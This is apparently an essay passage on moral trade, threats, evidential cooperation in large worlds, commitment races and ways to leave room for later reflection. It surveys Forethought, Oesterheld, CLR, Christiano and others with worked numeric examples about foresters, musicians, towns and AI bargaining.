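People who can make binding deals can also make binding threats. In Forethought's example, Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice does not. She can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her resources. Whether he gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. People who hold the best moral views may also be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of what they own to people who make them.

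Carrying out even a few threats could do enormous damage. Suppose people spend 99% of all resources on good things and 1% on carrying out threats. If good and bad count equally, the result is worth 99 − 1 = 98 out of 100. If a unit of bad counts 100 times as much as a unit of good, the result is worth 99 − 100 = −1, which is worse than an empty universe. Forethought is not sure that a legal system could reliably prevent such threats and still be acceptable to everyone.

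Concentrated power prevents trade in a simpler way, because a view that nobody in power holds has nobody to bargain for it. Suppose one person in 1,000 holds a view, and the people in power are a random sample of the population. If ten people hold all the power, there is about a 1% chance that at least one of them holds the view. With 1,000 people in power, the chance is about 63%, and with 10,000 it is nearly 100%. Rulers are not a random sample, though, and people who fight their way to power may be especially unlikely to hold some views.

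Distributing power widely doesn't guarantee that minorities can trade either. A majority might ban something that it doesn't value but a minority values highly, and voters might use their votes to show loyalty to their own group. An early settlement could also prevent all trade. If the first owners of the galaxies agreed that no one could ever transfer a share, later generations would be stuck with the original division even if they all wanted to change it.

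In an earlier book, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. He raised this to nearly 10% because of the arguments for convergence and trade, and later settled on 5–10%.

### Goods that everybody wants a little

The trades described so far depend on people wanting different things. But people may also share a weak preference, and Forethought argues that trades based on it could produce much larger gains. Imagine a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill her galaxy either with simulated copies of herself, which she values at 1,000 and nobody else values at all, or with happy civilisations, which all million people value at 1. If they act separately, each will choose the copies and get 1,000. If they all agree to create happy civilisations, each gets 1 from every galaxy, for a total of 1,000,000.

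Forethought calls such civilisations a moral public good, something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever provides it. But each owner would do even better by breaking the agreement while everyone else kept to it. She would get 999,999 from their galaxies and 1,000 from her own, which is 999 more than if she had cooperated. The same is true for all million owners, and if they all break the agreement, they are back to 1,000 each.

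In another of Forethought's examples, 10 billion people have $10,000 each, and value copies of themselves 5 billion times as much as the shared good. Acting separately, each spends $400 on basic needs and $9,600 on copies. If one person owned all the money, she would also spend $400 on basic needs and the rest on copies. But if everyone can agree to contribute together, the shared good receives $10 billion for each dollar a person gives. With the same preferences as before, each person then spends $100 on basic needs and $9,900 on the shared good.

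Forethought concludes that power should be widely spread, and that people need some way to make each other contribute to shared goods, as governments already do through taxes. Forethought's researchers had hoped that voluntary contracts would work too, but found the free-rider problem surprisingly hard to escape. With advanced technology, a person might alter her own mind so that she no longer wants the shared good and has no reason to contribute to it. People who accept the reasoning behind evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) might contribute without enforcement, since each would treat her own choice as evidence of what many similar agents will do.

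The results depend on how people's preferences work. Many people today seem to give a fixed fraction of their income to good causes, and rarely give more when they learn that a charity achieves more per dollar. Coordination would not change how much such people give. People might also coordinate within smaller groups. Suppose someone values a benefit to their nation 100 times as much as the same benefit to everyone. They would rather coordinate with a billion fellow nationals than with 10 billion people worldwide, because the group is a tenth the size but they value the benefit 100 times as much.

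If Forethought is right, a forecaster should pay close attention to what nearly everyone values slightly. Those shared preferences may be bad or useless. Forethought mentions that people might jointly punish wrongdoers excessively, or leave vast regions of space as nature reserves that achieve nothing. Reflection could also change which preferences people share. If it makes their values diverge, people who reflect first may have little left to fund together. If they agree before reflecting, they will fund whatever they value in common now, and may later consider it a waste.

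### Are unstable preferences too noisy to predict anything?

The voters in Dallas changed their views on immigration over a weekend, and most of that change had disappeared ten months later. A sceptic might conclude that preferences this unstable can't support a forecast about next year, let alone the next million years, and that idealised preferences would be the better guide because they don't depend on recent news.

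A preference can determine the distant future without lasting very long, because it only has to exist when someone makes the binding choice. Suppose a council of 20 will vote next month on whether to fell an ancient forest. Nobody can predict what the council will want in fifty years. But if 14 members say they will vote to fell the forest, the council will probably do so, and the effects will last for centuries even if the members soon regret the decision.

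Individual changes of mind can also cancel out in a large group. If a tenth of P's supporters abandon it each year and the same number of other people take it up, any supporter may change their mind, but P's total support stays the same. The changes don't cancel out when a single event, such as a war or a scandal, changes many minds at once.

Unstable preferences sometimes make the outcome easier to predict. Suppose the council votes on the forest every year, with a 30% chance each year that a majority will want to fell it. In most years the council wants to keep the forest, as its members would after reflection. But felling can't be undone, so if the yearly chances are independent, there is a 97% chance that the forest will be felled within ten years. The risk is lower if opinion changes slowly, because a majority for keeping the forest one year then makes the same result likely the next.

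The figures change if the council can also protect the forest permanently. Suppose that each year the council has a 30% chance of felling the forest, a 10% chance of protecting it, and a 60% chance of doing neither. The forest then has a 25% chance of surviving. A forecaster can work this out without knowing what any member will think in a particular year, as long as the yearly chances are roughly right.

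The sceptic has a stronger case when the binding choice is far away and a few people will make it. If a single ruler will decide the forest's future in 200 years, today's opinions are almost no help in predicting the decision. But idealised preferences may not help much either. The forecaster would have to predict both what an unborn ruler would conclude after reflection and whether they would act on it, and the conclusion may depend on the order in which they meet the arguments. With so little evidence, the forecast should be a wide range, which in the example with P is 20% to 70%. To narrow it, a forecaster should find out how much people will commit before they reflect.

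## Which of a distant partner's values should cooperation serve?

Someone who wants to cooperate with another agent has to choose which of that agent's preferences to serve. The choice is hardest in evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), where the partners can never communicate, so neither can ask what the other wants now or would want after more thought.

### The donation game

Oesterheld introduces ECL with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter and must reply with C for cooperate or D for defect, without talking to one another. Each C earns $2 for each of the other 19 players, and each D earns $5 for the player who sends it. The players care only about their own money.

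If everybody defects, each gets $5. If everybody cooperates, each gets 19 × $2 = $38. But a player who defects while the other 19 cooperate gets $43, and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Whatever the others do, a player is $5 better off defecting.

Hofstadter also says in the letter that he picked the players because they think alike about such puzzles. If they were exact copies in identical rooms, they would all send the same reply, so the only possible payoffs would be $38 and $5, and a player who found herself cooperating could expect $38. Hofstadter compares this to arithmetic. Two pupils who correctly divide 507 by 13 will both write 39, though neither has influenced the other.

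Cooperation can pay even if the players aren't perfect copies. Suppose a player thinks her own cooperation raises the chance that each other player cooperates by d. Cooperating then brings her an expected $38 × d and costs her $5, so it pays if d is above about 13%.

Causal decision theorists reject this reasoning because they judge an act by what it causes, and one player's letter has no effect on the others. The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has already filled a box or left it empty, depending on what it expected the player to choose. In a survey that Oesterheld cites, about 30% of philosophers gave the causal theorists' answer and about 20% gave the other. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to side with the causal theorists.

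Critics add that acting on correlations can make people avoid what is good for them. Suppose a gene makes people chew gum and also gives them throat abscesses, while the gum slightly protects against abscesses. Chewers die of abscesses more often than other people, but it would be silly to give up gum for that reason. Oesterheld replies that a gene produces this correlation, whereas the players' choices in the donation game are correlated because the players reason in the same way. Also, someone who has read about the gene and decides by argument learns little about her genes from her decision. This answers the gum example, but it won't persuade a causal theorist, who ignores both kinds of correlation.

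### Partners beyond reach

People on Earth seldom reason so similarly, and they usually have better evidence about what others will do. Oesterheld therefore applies the argument to a universe large enough to contain many agents who think about such puzzles as we do. Suppose an agent cares only about reducing suffering but lives where little suffering remains. She can do 1 unit of good for her own cause or 100 for agents who value art and science. Far away, an art lover who already has plenty of art could relieve a great deal of suffering while giving up little of it. If they think alike, each has reason to help the other's cause. Her choice can be only weakly correlated with each other agent's if there are enough agents. If each of a billion agents is 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate given that she does, she can expect 10 million more cooperators when she cooperates.

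A cooperator can only serve a distant partner's preferences about what happens in the cooperator's own region. Oesterheld imagines a species, the Namuhs, who care only about other Namuhs, so nobody elsewhere can do anything for them. Finnveden (2023), in *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds*, uses the term "universe-wide values" for values that would give most weight to distant effects if those effects were large enough.

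What people want for distant places can differ from what they want at home. A parent may support legal marijuana and still be upset when their daughter smokes it. In a study by Bain and colleagues that Oesterheld describes, people considered how changes such as legalising marijuana would affect society in 2050. They supported a change most reliably when they expected it to make people more caring and moral. Oesterheld treats this as tentative evidence about what agents might want for strangers' worlds. The gap between near and distant concerns also raises the question of idealisation, because some people regard it as a bias that reflection would remove.

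### Idealising a stranger

Oesterheld advises following a partner's own meta-preferences for self-interested reasons: an agent who does so can expect correlated partners to follow hers.

A cooperator should limit how far she idealises a partner's values, because the partner decides whether to cooperate according to the preferences that guide her actions now. Support for the values that others ascribe to the partner "on reflection" gives her no reason to cooperate if she would reject those values, but it does give her a reason if she wants her later conclusions to prevail. Oesterheld argues on similar grounds that cooperators should count every preference that guides a partner's choices, moral or not.

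A partner's meta-preferences may not determine which of her values a cooperator should serve. If her conclusions depend on the order in which she hears the arguments, and she has no view about which order is right, the cooperator can at best serve what the possible conclusions have in common or divide its help among them.

Meta-preferences can be unstable too. Oesterheld thinks more agents probably want others to act on their reflected values than on their unreflected ones, mainly because people argue about morality and take one another's views seriously. For example, Oesterheld is unsure how much insect suffering matters and would benefit if others thought about it. But people often favour moral debate partly because they expect their own side to win, and some of them must be wrong. Someone who learned that her side would lose might no longer want reflection to decide. A cooperator who defers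 to her meta-preferences would then have to choose between those she held before learning this and those she holds after.

Motivated idealisation, which Oesterheld calls "superrationalizing", is a more immediate danger. Oesterheld admits being tempted to think that conservationists who learned enough about wild animal suffering would want people to intervene in nature or even destroy habitats. Conservationists could just as easily decide that Oesterheld would love wild nature after spending enough time in it, and spread it to other planets on Oesterheld's behalf.

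A simple example shows how much can be lost when everyone serves only their own values. Suppose there are equal numbers of foresters, who value only forests, and musicians, who value only music, and each has a planet. A forester's planet can produce 1 unit of forest or 3 of music, and a musician's planet can produce 1 unit of music or 3 of forest. If they all serve their own values, each pair of one forester and one musician produces 1 unit of forest and 1 of music. If they serve each other's, each pair produces 3 units of each.

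Suppose every musician decides that foresters would love music if they listened properly, and so keeps her planet for music. Foresters who reason the same way will decide that musicians would come to love forests, and keep their planets for forests. Everyone believes they are cooperating, but production falls back to 1 and 1.

An agent can guard against this by asking whether she would accept the same procedure from a partner with the opposite view. She would readily accept a warning that a glass contains poison, but probably not being taken on repeated walks through beautiful scenery until she agreed with her partner.

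### Two promises made before reflection

Suppose instead that the foresters really would come to value music in place of forests, and that the musicians would not change. Before anyone has reflected, each agent must decide whether to promise to serve her partners' current values or whatever values they come to hold.

| What everyone promises | Forest from each pair of planets | Music from each pair of planets |
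|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| To serve partners' current values | 3 | 3 |
| To serve the values partners come to hold | 0 | 4 |

Under the first promise, musicians plant forests and foresters make music. A forester gets three times as much forest as she would have had alone. When she later comes to prefer music, she will wish the musicians had made music too, since there would be 4 units of music instead of 3. But she will still be better off than with no agreement, which would have left her with 1 unit.

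Under the second promise, foresters still make music, but the musicians use their own planets for music too. A forester who defers to her later self should welcome this, but one who stands by her current values gets no forest, so she would rather make no promise.

The musicians do best under the second promise, but this is a poor reason for them to choose it. Oesterheld points out that when an agent acts for a particular reason, it learns nothing from this about agents who don't share that reason. If the musicians choose a promise because it produces the most music, they should expect foresters to choose whatever produces the most forest. The two sides can more easily share a reason for promising to treat each partner's values as that partner now wishes. Under that promise, foresters who stand by their current values get forests, and foresters who would rather trust their later selves get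 music.

In practice, nobody would know that the foresters were going to change. Let r be the chance that they will come to prefer music, and suppose that a unit of either good is worth the same to anyone who values it. If the musicians give both groups equal weight, a planet of forest is worth 3(1 − r), because only unchanged foresters will value it. A planet of music is worth 1 to the musicians and r to the foresters. The musicians should plant forests if

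3(1 − r) > 1 + r,

that is, if r is below one half. So an agent who has promised to serve reflected values, and has to act now, will often do the same as one who has promised to serve current values. The promises lead to different actions when she has strong evidence about where reflection leads, or can wait and find out.

They also differ in what she can expect in return. Distant partners can't see what she concludes, so they can only serve what they think agents like her tend to conclude. If she reflects carefully and reaches a rare view, she may get very little help with it. Partners also have to guess her current values, though these may be easier to infer. Treutlein's *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* treats ECL as a bargaining problem in which agents are unsure of one another's values and circumstances.

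### Why not wait?

One reason to promise early is that information can remove the incentive to cooperate. In another version of the donation game, a postal worker with an excellent record of predicting replies tells a player that 18 of the other 19 will defect. She would get $2 by cooperating and $7 by defecting, and her own choice no longer gives her new evidence about theirs. The postal worker tells the other players similar things, so nearly all of them defect. They would have done better by committing to cooperate before hearing the predictions.

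*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a list of objections and replies, makes a similar point about ECL. It suggests that people may need to lock in some commitments early because their evidential influence over distant agents might shrink with time. But the harmful information in the game is about what the partners will do, and someone could spend years considering whether forests matter without learning anything about that. The argument is therefore a stronger reason to promise cooperation early than to decide early which values it should serve, though it may be hard to study partners' values for long without also learning about their choices.

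An agent who commits hastily gets evidence mainly about others who commit at the same stage and for the same reasons. If she has hardly thought about what her partners want, she should expect the help she receives to be just as careless. Finnveden thinks later generations will be better placed to act on ECL because they will know more about which values exist, and worries that people who believe they are in a commitment race will make unwise commitments before then.

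CLR's post on cooperation heuristics, by contrast, mentions encouraging people who are undecided about ethics to follow the multiverse-wide compromise instead of deliberating. This would save them effort and fits a promise to serve current values, but it is a poor fit for a promise to serve reflected values, because if every undecided agent followed the advice, fewer would ever reach reflected values for their partners to serve.

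### Would many agents make the same promise?

Real agents do not all have the same clearly defined option to cooperate. One may control a planet and another a research budget, and they may disagree about what counts as doing nothing. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* mentions unpublished work arguing that these differences are severe enough to make ECL irrelevant. The paper itself argues that they reduce the value of ECL without removing it, because agents can make a more general commitment to do their best, from then on, for the combined values of the agents they cooperate with.

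This reply depends on three claims: such a commitment is natural enough for many different agents to think of it, agents can make it, and they are in similar situations when they decide whether to make it. If all three are true, it doesn't matter that their later actions look nothing alike.

A commenter on the list accepts that this is possible but is not convinced, because intending to serve the combined values is different from making one's future self do so. Suppose a musician makes the general promise today, and in ten years has a chance to plant a forest, which would set her music back somewhat. If she plants it after weighing that particular case, her choice is evidence about what others do in similar cases. The commenter doubts that it is also evidence that anyone made a general promise ten years earlier, or kept one.

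DiGiovanni raises a related doubt about updateless agents in general, asking why a later self would honour a commitment it no longer wants to keep. Reflection makes this problem worse for promises about values, because the later musician may dislike what the promise requires and may also have stopped believing the argument that led her to make it.

People could try cruder methods, such as joining communities with different values so that they come to care about more things. The commenter would be very wary of changing their values irreversibly because of such a complicated argument. Unlike an ideal agent, a person can't arrange to change back if the argument turns out to be confused. Also, the more specific the method, the fewer distant agents will face the same choice about whether to use it.

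The claim that the commitment is natural also has a weakness, because the general promise may seem natural to so many agents partly because it leaves open the questions that would divide them. "Combined values" could mean current or reflected values, with any weight given to each agent. Foresters and musicians could make the same promise in the same words and then act on different readings of it.

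Other critics doubt that agents with different values are correlated at all. *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (Buhler 2023) argues that, to be correlated, two agents must accept the same decision theory, process evidence in similar ways and have encountered compatible evidence. For example, Alice's decisions are far more likely to match those of her pre-lunch self, who shares her values, than those of a stranger in another part of the universe. Buhler concludes that people should by default pursue their own goals as if they had never heard of ECL. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (2025), DiGiovanni also finds it plausible that agents are much more correlated with those who share their values.

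One reason to think otherwise, given by Finnveden, is that the case for ECL looks much the same whatever values an agent holds. Finnveden is uncertain but guesses that a person's decisions are at least 10% as much evidence about people with different values as about people with the same ones. That may be too little for the foresters and musicians to gain from cooperating. When a musician gives up 1 unit of her own music, she should expect other musicians to do the same, so she gains only if enough foresters each produce 3 units of music in return. If the two groups are the same size, her decision must be more than a third as strongly correlated with the foresters' decisions as with other musicians'. At 10%, cooperation would benefit her only if her partners could produce more than ten times what she gives up.

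If agents are correlated only with those who share their current values, a promise to serve those values requires almost nothing of them, because they and their partners already want the same things. A promise to serve the values their partners hold after reflection could still matter, because agents who agree today may reach different conclusions. Like the two brothers before dinner, each could gain by agreeing to help whoever turns out to have more use for the help. But each would have to keep the promise after reflection, which the commenter and DiGiovanni doubt would happen.

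## How can an early agreement leave room for later reflection?

Aston and Barrow could have given each other the assurance they needed at the signing without a livestock ban that would outlast Barrow's interest in the forest. But any clause that lets one party reconsider gives the other less to rely on, so someone has to give something up for the freedom to reflect.

### Expiry dates, options and open terms

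A sunset clause ends an agreement on a fixed date unless the parties renew it. With a thirty-year term, Barrow could have brought in cattle soon after changing its mind. But an end date suits Barrow's promise better than Aston's. Aston keeps the benefit of each year without livestock, even if herds arrive later. Barrow wanted an old forest to survive, so thirty years of protection would have been worth much less to it if Aston could log the forest as soon as the term ended. The towns would also have to choose the date before they knew how long reflection would take, and any new terms would depend on how powerful each town was when the agreement expired.

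Sellers can leave room for later reflection by reserving the right to buy back what they sell. In the remote valley example, the sellers got $2,000 a share and later valued each share at $50,000. Suppose each had kept the right to buy her share back for $3,000 after thirty years. If a buyer thinks there is a 40% chance that the seller will use this right, the share is worth 0.6 × $50,000 + 0.4 × $3,000 = $31,200 to the buyer, who should still be glad to pay $2,000.

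However, a seller who still cared nothing for wilderness would also use the right, because she could buy the share for $3,000 and sell it back for nearly $50,000. The contract could prevent this by requiring anyone who buys a share back to leave it wild, but that would bind the owner again if she changed her mind a second time.

An agreement can also depend on what the parties value after reflection. For example, the towns could have agreed to divide the island in thirty years according to how much use each then had for land. Like the brothers' pizza rule, this would have insured them but rewarded false claims. A town might also gain without lying, by steering its own reflection and then reporting the result truthfully.

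Suppose a town gets 2,000 extra hectares if it concludes that it has great use for land. It has an 80% chance of concluding this if its people hear the case for farming first, and 40% if they hear the case for wilderness first. Putting farming first therefore gains the town (0.8 − 0.4) × 2,000 = 800 hectares on average. If both towns do this, both may come to want most of the island.

The towns could remove this temptation by fixing the size of each share and letting only its use depend on later values, but they would lose the insurance. They could ask a neutral body to set the reading list, but they would have to choose that body before reflecting. Or they could let a town have 2,000 more hectares only if it gave up its fishing rights. A town that had talked itself into wanting land would have to give up something else it valued. Nobody would need to inspect the town's values, but a town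 with nothing to give up would get no help.

### A delay before promises bind

Parties in a commitment race may feel they cannot wait even a day before committing. The boomerang protocol would slow them down by making every commitment provisional for a fixed period. It is as if a driver in a game of Chicken threw out her steering wheel and it flew back, giving her one last chance to catch it.

The protocol needs a shared register, kept by an international body or on a blockchain, for example, to record when each party publishes a commitment. Before the waiting period ends, the party submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw the commitment, which it opens afterwards. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment, so a party gains nothing by revealing its decision early. A party can make its decision depend on a rival's only if the rival's waiting period ends first.

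Suppose two drivers are heading toward each other, and each loses 100 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver loses 20 and the other gains 10. Alice publishes a commitment to go straight, and a second later Bob, who hasn't seen hers, publishes the same commitment. Each has a minute to reconsider. Because Bob's minute ends after Alice's, he can submit a decision to withdraw his commitment if she keeps hers. She keeps hers, so Bob's is withdrawn and he swerves, losing 20 instead of 100.

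The delay also gives them time to think of something better. Under a further rule, Bob can let Alice's decision depend on a promise he makes later. He offers to stop his car, declare her the braver driver and pay her 1 if she withdraws. Alice then gains 11, and Bob loses only 1.

The protocol still rewards whoever publishes first, so the drivers will race to the register, though speed should make no difference after that. A driver might also bind herself by some other method that takes effect at once. A defender of the protocol replies that the driver who publishes first doesn't need another method, because her commitment becomes final before her rival's, but this gives a driver who expects to come second no reason to use the register. Bob might also refuse to withdraw because he wants a reputation for ruthlessness.

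A minute or a month may be long enough to notice that two demands clash, but it is too short for people to work out what they value. A thirty-year waiting period would leave the towns without a binding agreement for all that time, and either could withdraw once the terms stopped suiting it. The agreement would then no longer work as insurance, just as the farmers' deal would fail if either farmer could withdraw after hearing the forecast.

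### Revising an old policy

An updateless agent may settle on its policy before it has thought of some important possibility, just as a player may discover a rule halfway through a board game. Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and Sylvester Kollin address this problem in *Open-minded updatelessness*.

A closed-minded agent sticks to its plan even when it discovers a possibility it had not considered. An open-minded agent estimates the probability it should have given that possibility at the start, then switches to the policy that would have been best given that probability, provided the policy is consistent with what the agent has already done.

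In their example, Alice plays Chicken against a predictor who moves first. A normal predictor foresees her policy and swerves if she would go straight whatever he did. A crazy predictor always goes straight. Alice has never thought of the crazy kind, so she plans to go straight in every case. This plan scores 0 against a normal predictor and −10 against a crazy one. Then she sees the predictor go straight, and it occurs to her that he may be crazy. Swerving now would score −1. A closed-minded Alice will keep to her plan and crash, but an open-minded Alice will swerve if she decides she should have given crazy predictors more than a 10% chance at the start.

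A normal predictor can exploit this. If he foresees that Alice will swerve when she thinks of a crazy predictor, he can make her think of one by going straight. Macé, Clifton and Kollin show that an agent cannot always both avoid such exploitation and follow the policy that its improved understanding recommends, and they would rather accept some exploitation.

They don't settle whether an agent should also be open-minded about its values. An earlier self would usually want its policy to account for possibilities it had overlooked, but it may not want its later self's values to count at all. They note that an agent might choose to become closed-minded because it fears that staying open-minded will lead it to preferences it doesn't now endorse, which is much the same reason the young Russian signed his deed.

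Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (updateless decision theory, 2024) gives a reason not to be bound by one's first view. Demski imagines Omega, the being from *Counterfactual Mugging*, coming back every week to ask for another $100 because of the same coin toss. A fully updateless agent will pay forever, though by the hundredth week many people would feel foolish paying.

Demski then supposes that people want to give an AI system their own starting beliefs but can't tell which of two sets is theirs. The system could find out later, and acting on an average of the two might be catastrophic, so people would want it to learn which set is theirs and drop the other. Demski thinks people are in the same position, because they are still working out which starting beliefs they endorse. Someone unsure of her values could make a similar argument, but only if she already trusts the process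 that will settle them.

### Making a clash less costly

Some parties will lock in incompatible demands anyway. The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda of April 2026 describes two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may bind their successors before either finds out. The two systems could instead make demands that lapse if they are incompatible, but each may fear that a rival who knew this would exploit it by demanding more.

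The agenda recommends safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to the way parties bargain that leave them all at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with. In symbols, with p for the original strategies, f(p) for the changed ones and uᵢ for the payoff to party i:

uᵢ(f(p)) ≥ uᵢ(p) for every party i and every p

At least one party must also do strictly better in some case. The parties do not need to agree on what would be fair.

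For example, the two systems could make the same demands as before but agree to settle any clash by simulating a war and honouring the result. If a real war would destroy half the resource and each side had an even chance of winning the rest, each could expect 25% of the resource from a real war and 50% from a simulated one. The agenda mentions single combat as a historical precedent.

Another method is to adopt a surrogate goal. Suppose a town fears that a rival will threaten its forest. It could appoint a representative who cares slightly more about a worthless statue than about the forest, and who gives in to threats against the statue just as readily. The rival then has reason to threaten the statue instead. If the rival carries out the threat, the town loses nothing it cares about.

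However, making conflict less damaging may encourage bolder demands. Suppose one system is choosing between demanding 60% and 80%, and a clash would have the results just described.

| Demand | Chance that the rival yields | Expected share with a real war | Expected share with a simulated war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 53% | 58% |
| 80% | 50% | 52.5% | 65% |

The system should demand 60% if a clash would mean a real war, but 80% if the war would only be simulated. In the simulated case, its rival's expected share falls from 37% to 35%, so the rival would have been better off refusing to take part.

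A party will therefore want assurance that joining won't lead others to demand more of it. The agenda considers two conditions. Participation independence means that a system makes the same demand whether or not its rival joins. Foreknowledge independence means that it makes the same demand it would have made had it known in advance that the rival would refuse. A system that demands 60% either way, but would have demanded 50% had it known the rival would refuse, meets only the first condition. CLR's researchers have not settled whether both are necessary.

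The parties must also agree on which improvement to use, and this could restart the original dispute. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) study this problem in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, using programs that can read each other's code. In their example, two people's AI assistants must agree on a time for a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants insist on different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0.

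Each assistant may insist on its own person's favourite slot because it expects the other to give way. A renegotiation program would also insist by default, but it would first check whether the other program would also renegotiate. If so, and if their default choices would clash, each would propose an alternative. They would adopt it if the proposals matched, and otherwise keep their default choices. Here, both could propose slot 3 and get 1 instead of 0.

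An outcome is efficient if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about their beliefs, each party is willing to accept a fallback that gives everyone the lowest payoff they could get in any efficient outcome. Here, slot 3 gives each person that payoff, which is 1. Offering this fallback is safe because the other side gets no more from it than from giving in completely, so it has no reason to bargain harder.

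The guarantee is weaker if the parties are dividing a resource that either could take entirely. Each party's worst efficient outcome is then to get none of it, so the guarantee rules out only outcomes worse than that. The proof also assumes that the parties choose their programs independently, can read each other's code exactly, and do not expect anyone to punish them for being willing to renegotiate.

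Early decisions could also make these improvements impossible. In one example from the agenda, developers forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. The developers could have avoided this by letting the system adopt surrogate goals without approval when it has no way to consult people.

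Even when these improvements work, they do not change the original demands. A simulated war would save the half of the resource that a real war would destroy, but the winner would still be bound by a demand it made before reflecting.

### Reflecting while others compete

The AI researcher Paul Christiano wants to stop competition from shaping what people come to value. People could pause competition while they reflect, but they would have to halt all wars and any economic growth that might give one side an advantage. Christiano instead proposes separating deliberation from competition. For example, two people, Alice and Bob, would each have an AI system that earned money, protected them and gained influence for them. Meanwhile, they would learn, talk and decide what they wanted without hurrying, and then tell their systems how to use that influence. Christiano guesses that society loses only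 about a billionth of the future's value for each year of delay.

*Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* gives a deliberately simplified list of the assumptions behind this plan: almost all powerful people start with good values, they can easily choose a good way to reflect, and they can copy their worst rivals' methods of gaining power without adopting their goals. Even a small failure of the last assumption could add up. Suppose people who plan to reflect own 70% of all wealth, but their wealth grows by 4% a year while their rivals' grows by 5%. After a century, their share will fall to about 47%.

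People who reflect together can also manipulate each other. Alice and Bob learn by talking, but either can mislead the other or play on the other's fears. Each may therefore rush to become cleverer than the other, or hand over the thinking to an AI system they don't fully trust. They could reflect separately, but then they would stop learning from each other and might not be able to trust each other when they met again. Christiano doubts that there is a clean solution. If Alice has an AI system that does whatever she intends, a rival could also defeat it by changing what she intends.

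Their bargaining positions may change too. Alice and Bob might be willing to promise each other fair treatment while neither knows who will end up stronger. But if they talk slowly while their systems compete quickly, they may find out before they agree. Christiano suggests that they could agree early to avoid learning who won until they have settled their terms. Or they could agree that the winner will later divide everything according to a careful prediction of the terms they would have reached without knowing who would win. Either way, they must make at least one binding promise before they have reflected.

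Competition can also correct people's mistakes. Christiano admits he is glad that some bad habits of thought will probably die out because the people who have them will lose influence. If an AI system protected everyone's share, a community that reasoned badly could keep its resources forever and spend them on something nobody really wanted. Wei Dai goes further, suggesting that people now rely on habits of thought that spread partly because societies adopted them to avoid being conquered or falling behind. Without that pressure, they might drift the way fashions in clothing do.

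Dai thinks we could easily lose more than half of the future's potential value to poor deliberation. Christiano guesses that we would lose 10% to mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% to mistakes that are harder to avoid. He thinks competition might prevent about half of the easier mistakes but few of the harder ones. By those figures, decoupling deliberation from competition would give up a benefit worth about 5% of the future's potential value.

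Competition is an unreliable way to learn about values. A society will soon suffer if it misjudges how to grow food, but it may prosper despite being wrong about whether forests matter. Christiano hopes people can keep some safer kinds of competition, such as countries trying to be the best place to live. He also favours restricting some of the binding commitments that AI might make possible, since he thinks much of the danger comes from people locking in a poor view.

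### Committing now and filling in the details later

Gloor's conditional commitment, which is to honour whatever promise one later concludes one should have made, fixes almost nothing in advance. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* recommends a similar promise, which it calls the great commitment. In one example, a man is dying of thirst in the desert, and an excellent predictor will drive him to town only if it expects him to pay $1,000 on arrival. Once he is in town, he gains nothing by paying, but the great commitment requires him to pay because he would have wanted to commit to it beforehand. The predictor rescues him because it expects him to keep this commitment.

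Another example shows how much the unstated details can matter. A woman must take one of two open boxes. The first will cover her home in glitter, which will take hours to clean up. The second contains a bomb, which a predictor would have put there only if it expected her to avoid the box on seeing the bomb. The predictor is wrong once in a trillion trillion times. If her policy were to take the second box even with a bomb in it, the box would almost certainly have been empty and she would have had nothing to clean up. The essay therefore argues that the great commitment requires her to take the second box, even though she can see the bomb and will burn to death.

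She might say that she never meant her promise to cover such a case. But the more freedom she has to decide later what she meant, the less anyone else can rely on her. The promise also doesn't specify which values she should use to judge her past commitments. Under Gloor's wording, Barrow could say after thirty years that signing the treaty was right given what it valued then, or wrong given what it values now.

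### Questions that come before reflection

Many of these designs leave the hardest choices to a wiser self or a wiser AI system. In 2025, DiGiovanni argued that some philosophical questions need attention before anyone makes irreversible decisions, because the answers determine what counts as becoming wiser. These questions involve what he calls wisdom concepts, such as what ideal reflection is, how to choose starting beliefs, and which decision theory to follow. These concepts affect which decisions count as catastrophic mistakes, but no test can clearly show which view of them is correct.

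DiGiovanni imagines two copies of a very capable AI system that does what its makers intended. The copies are deciding whether to cooperate with distant civilisations. One estimates a 0.213 chance that a certain kind of distant mind reasons as it does. The other asks why it trusts the method behind that number, and the first replies that the method has worked before. But they disagree about what "worked" means for questions that nobody can check. They decide to consult an idealised version of their makers' views, then realise they don't know how to idealise those views.

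More time or intelligence may not solve this problem, because the system's initial attitudes will shape how it reflects and which successors it builds. For example, a system might promise to do whatever a perfectly wise version of its original self would have wanted, and define wisdom using its current theory of probability. If it later rejected that theory, the promise would still bind it to the old definition of wisdom.

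DiGiovanni thinks people may only need to consider these old philosophical disputes at a high level before powerful AI systems start making decisions, so that the first systems they rely on start with reasonable attitudes. One objection is that people can't settle the disputes in time, but his proposal requires much less than that. He also asks how little people could specify in advance and still be safe. That minimum may itself be hard to judge, because people have to decide what is good enough using the same untested standards.

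Aston and Barrow would face a small version of this problem if they tied their treaty to the values they held after reflection. They would have to decide when they signed it whether listening to lectures paid for by a cattle company counted as reflection.
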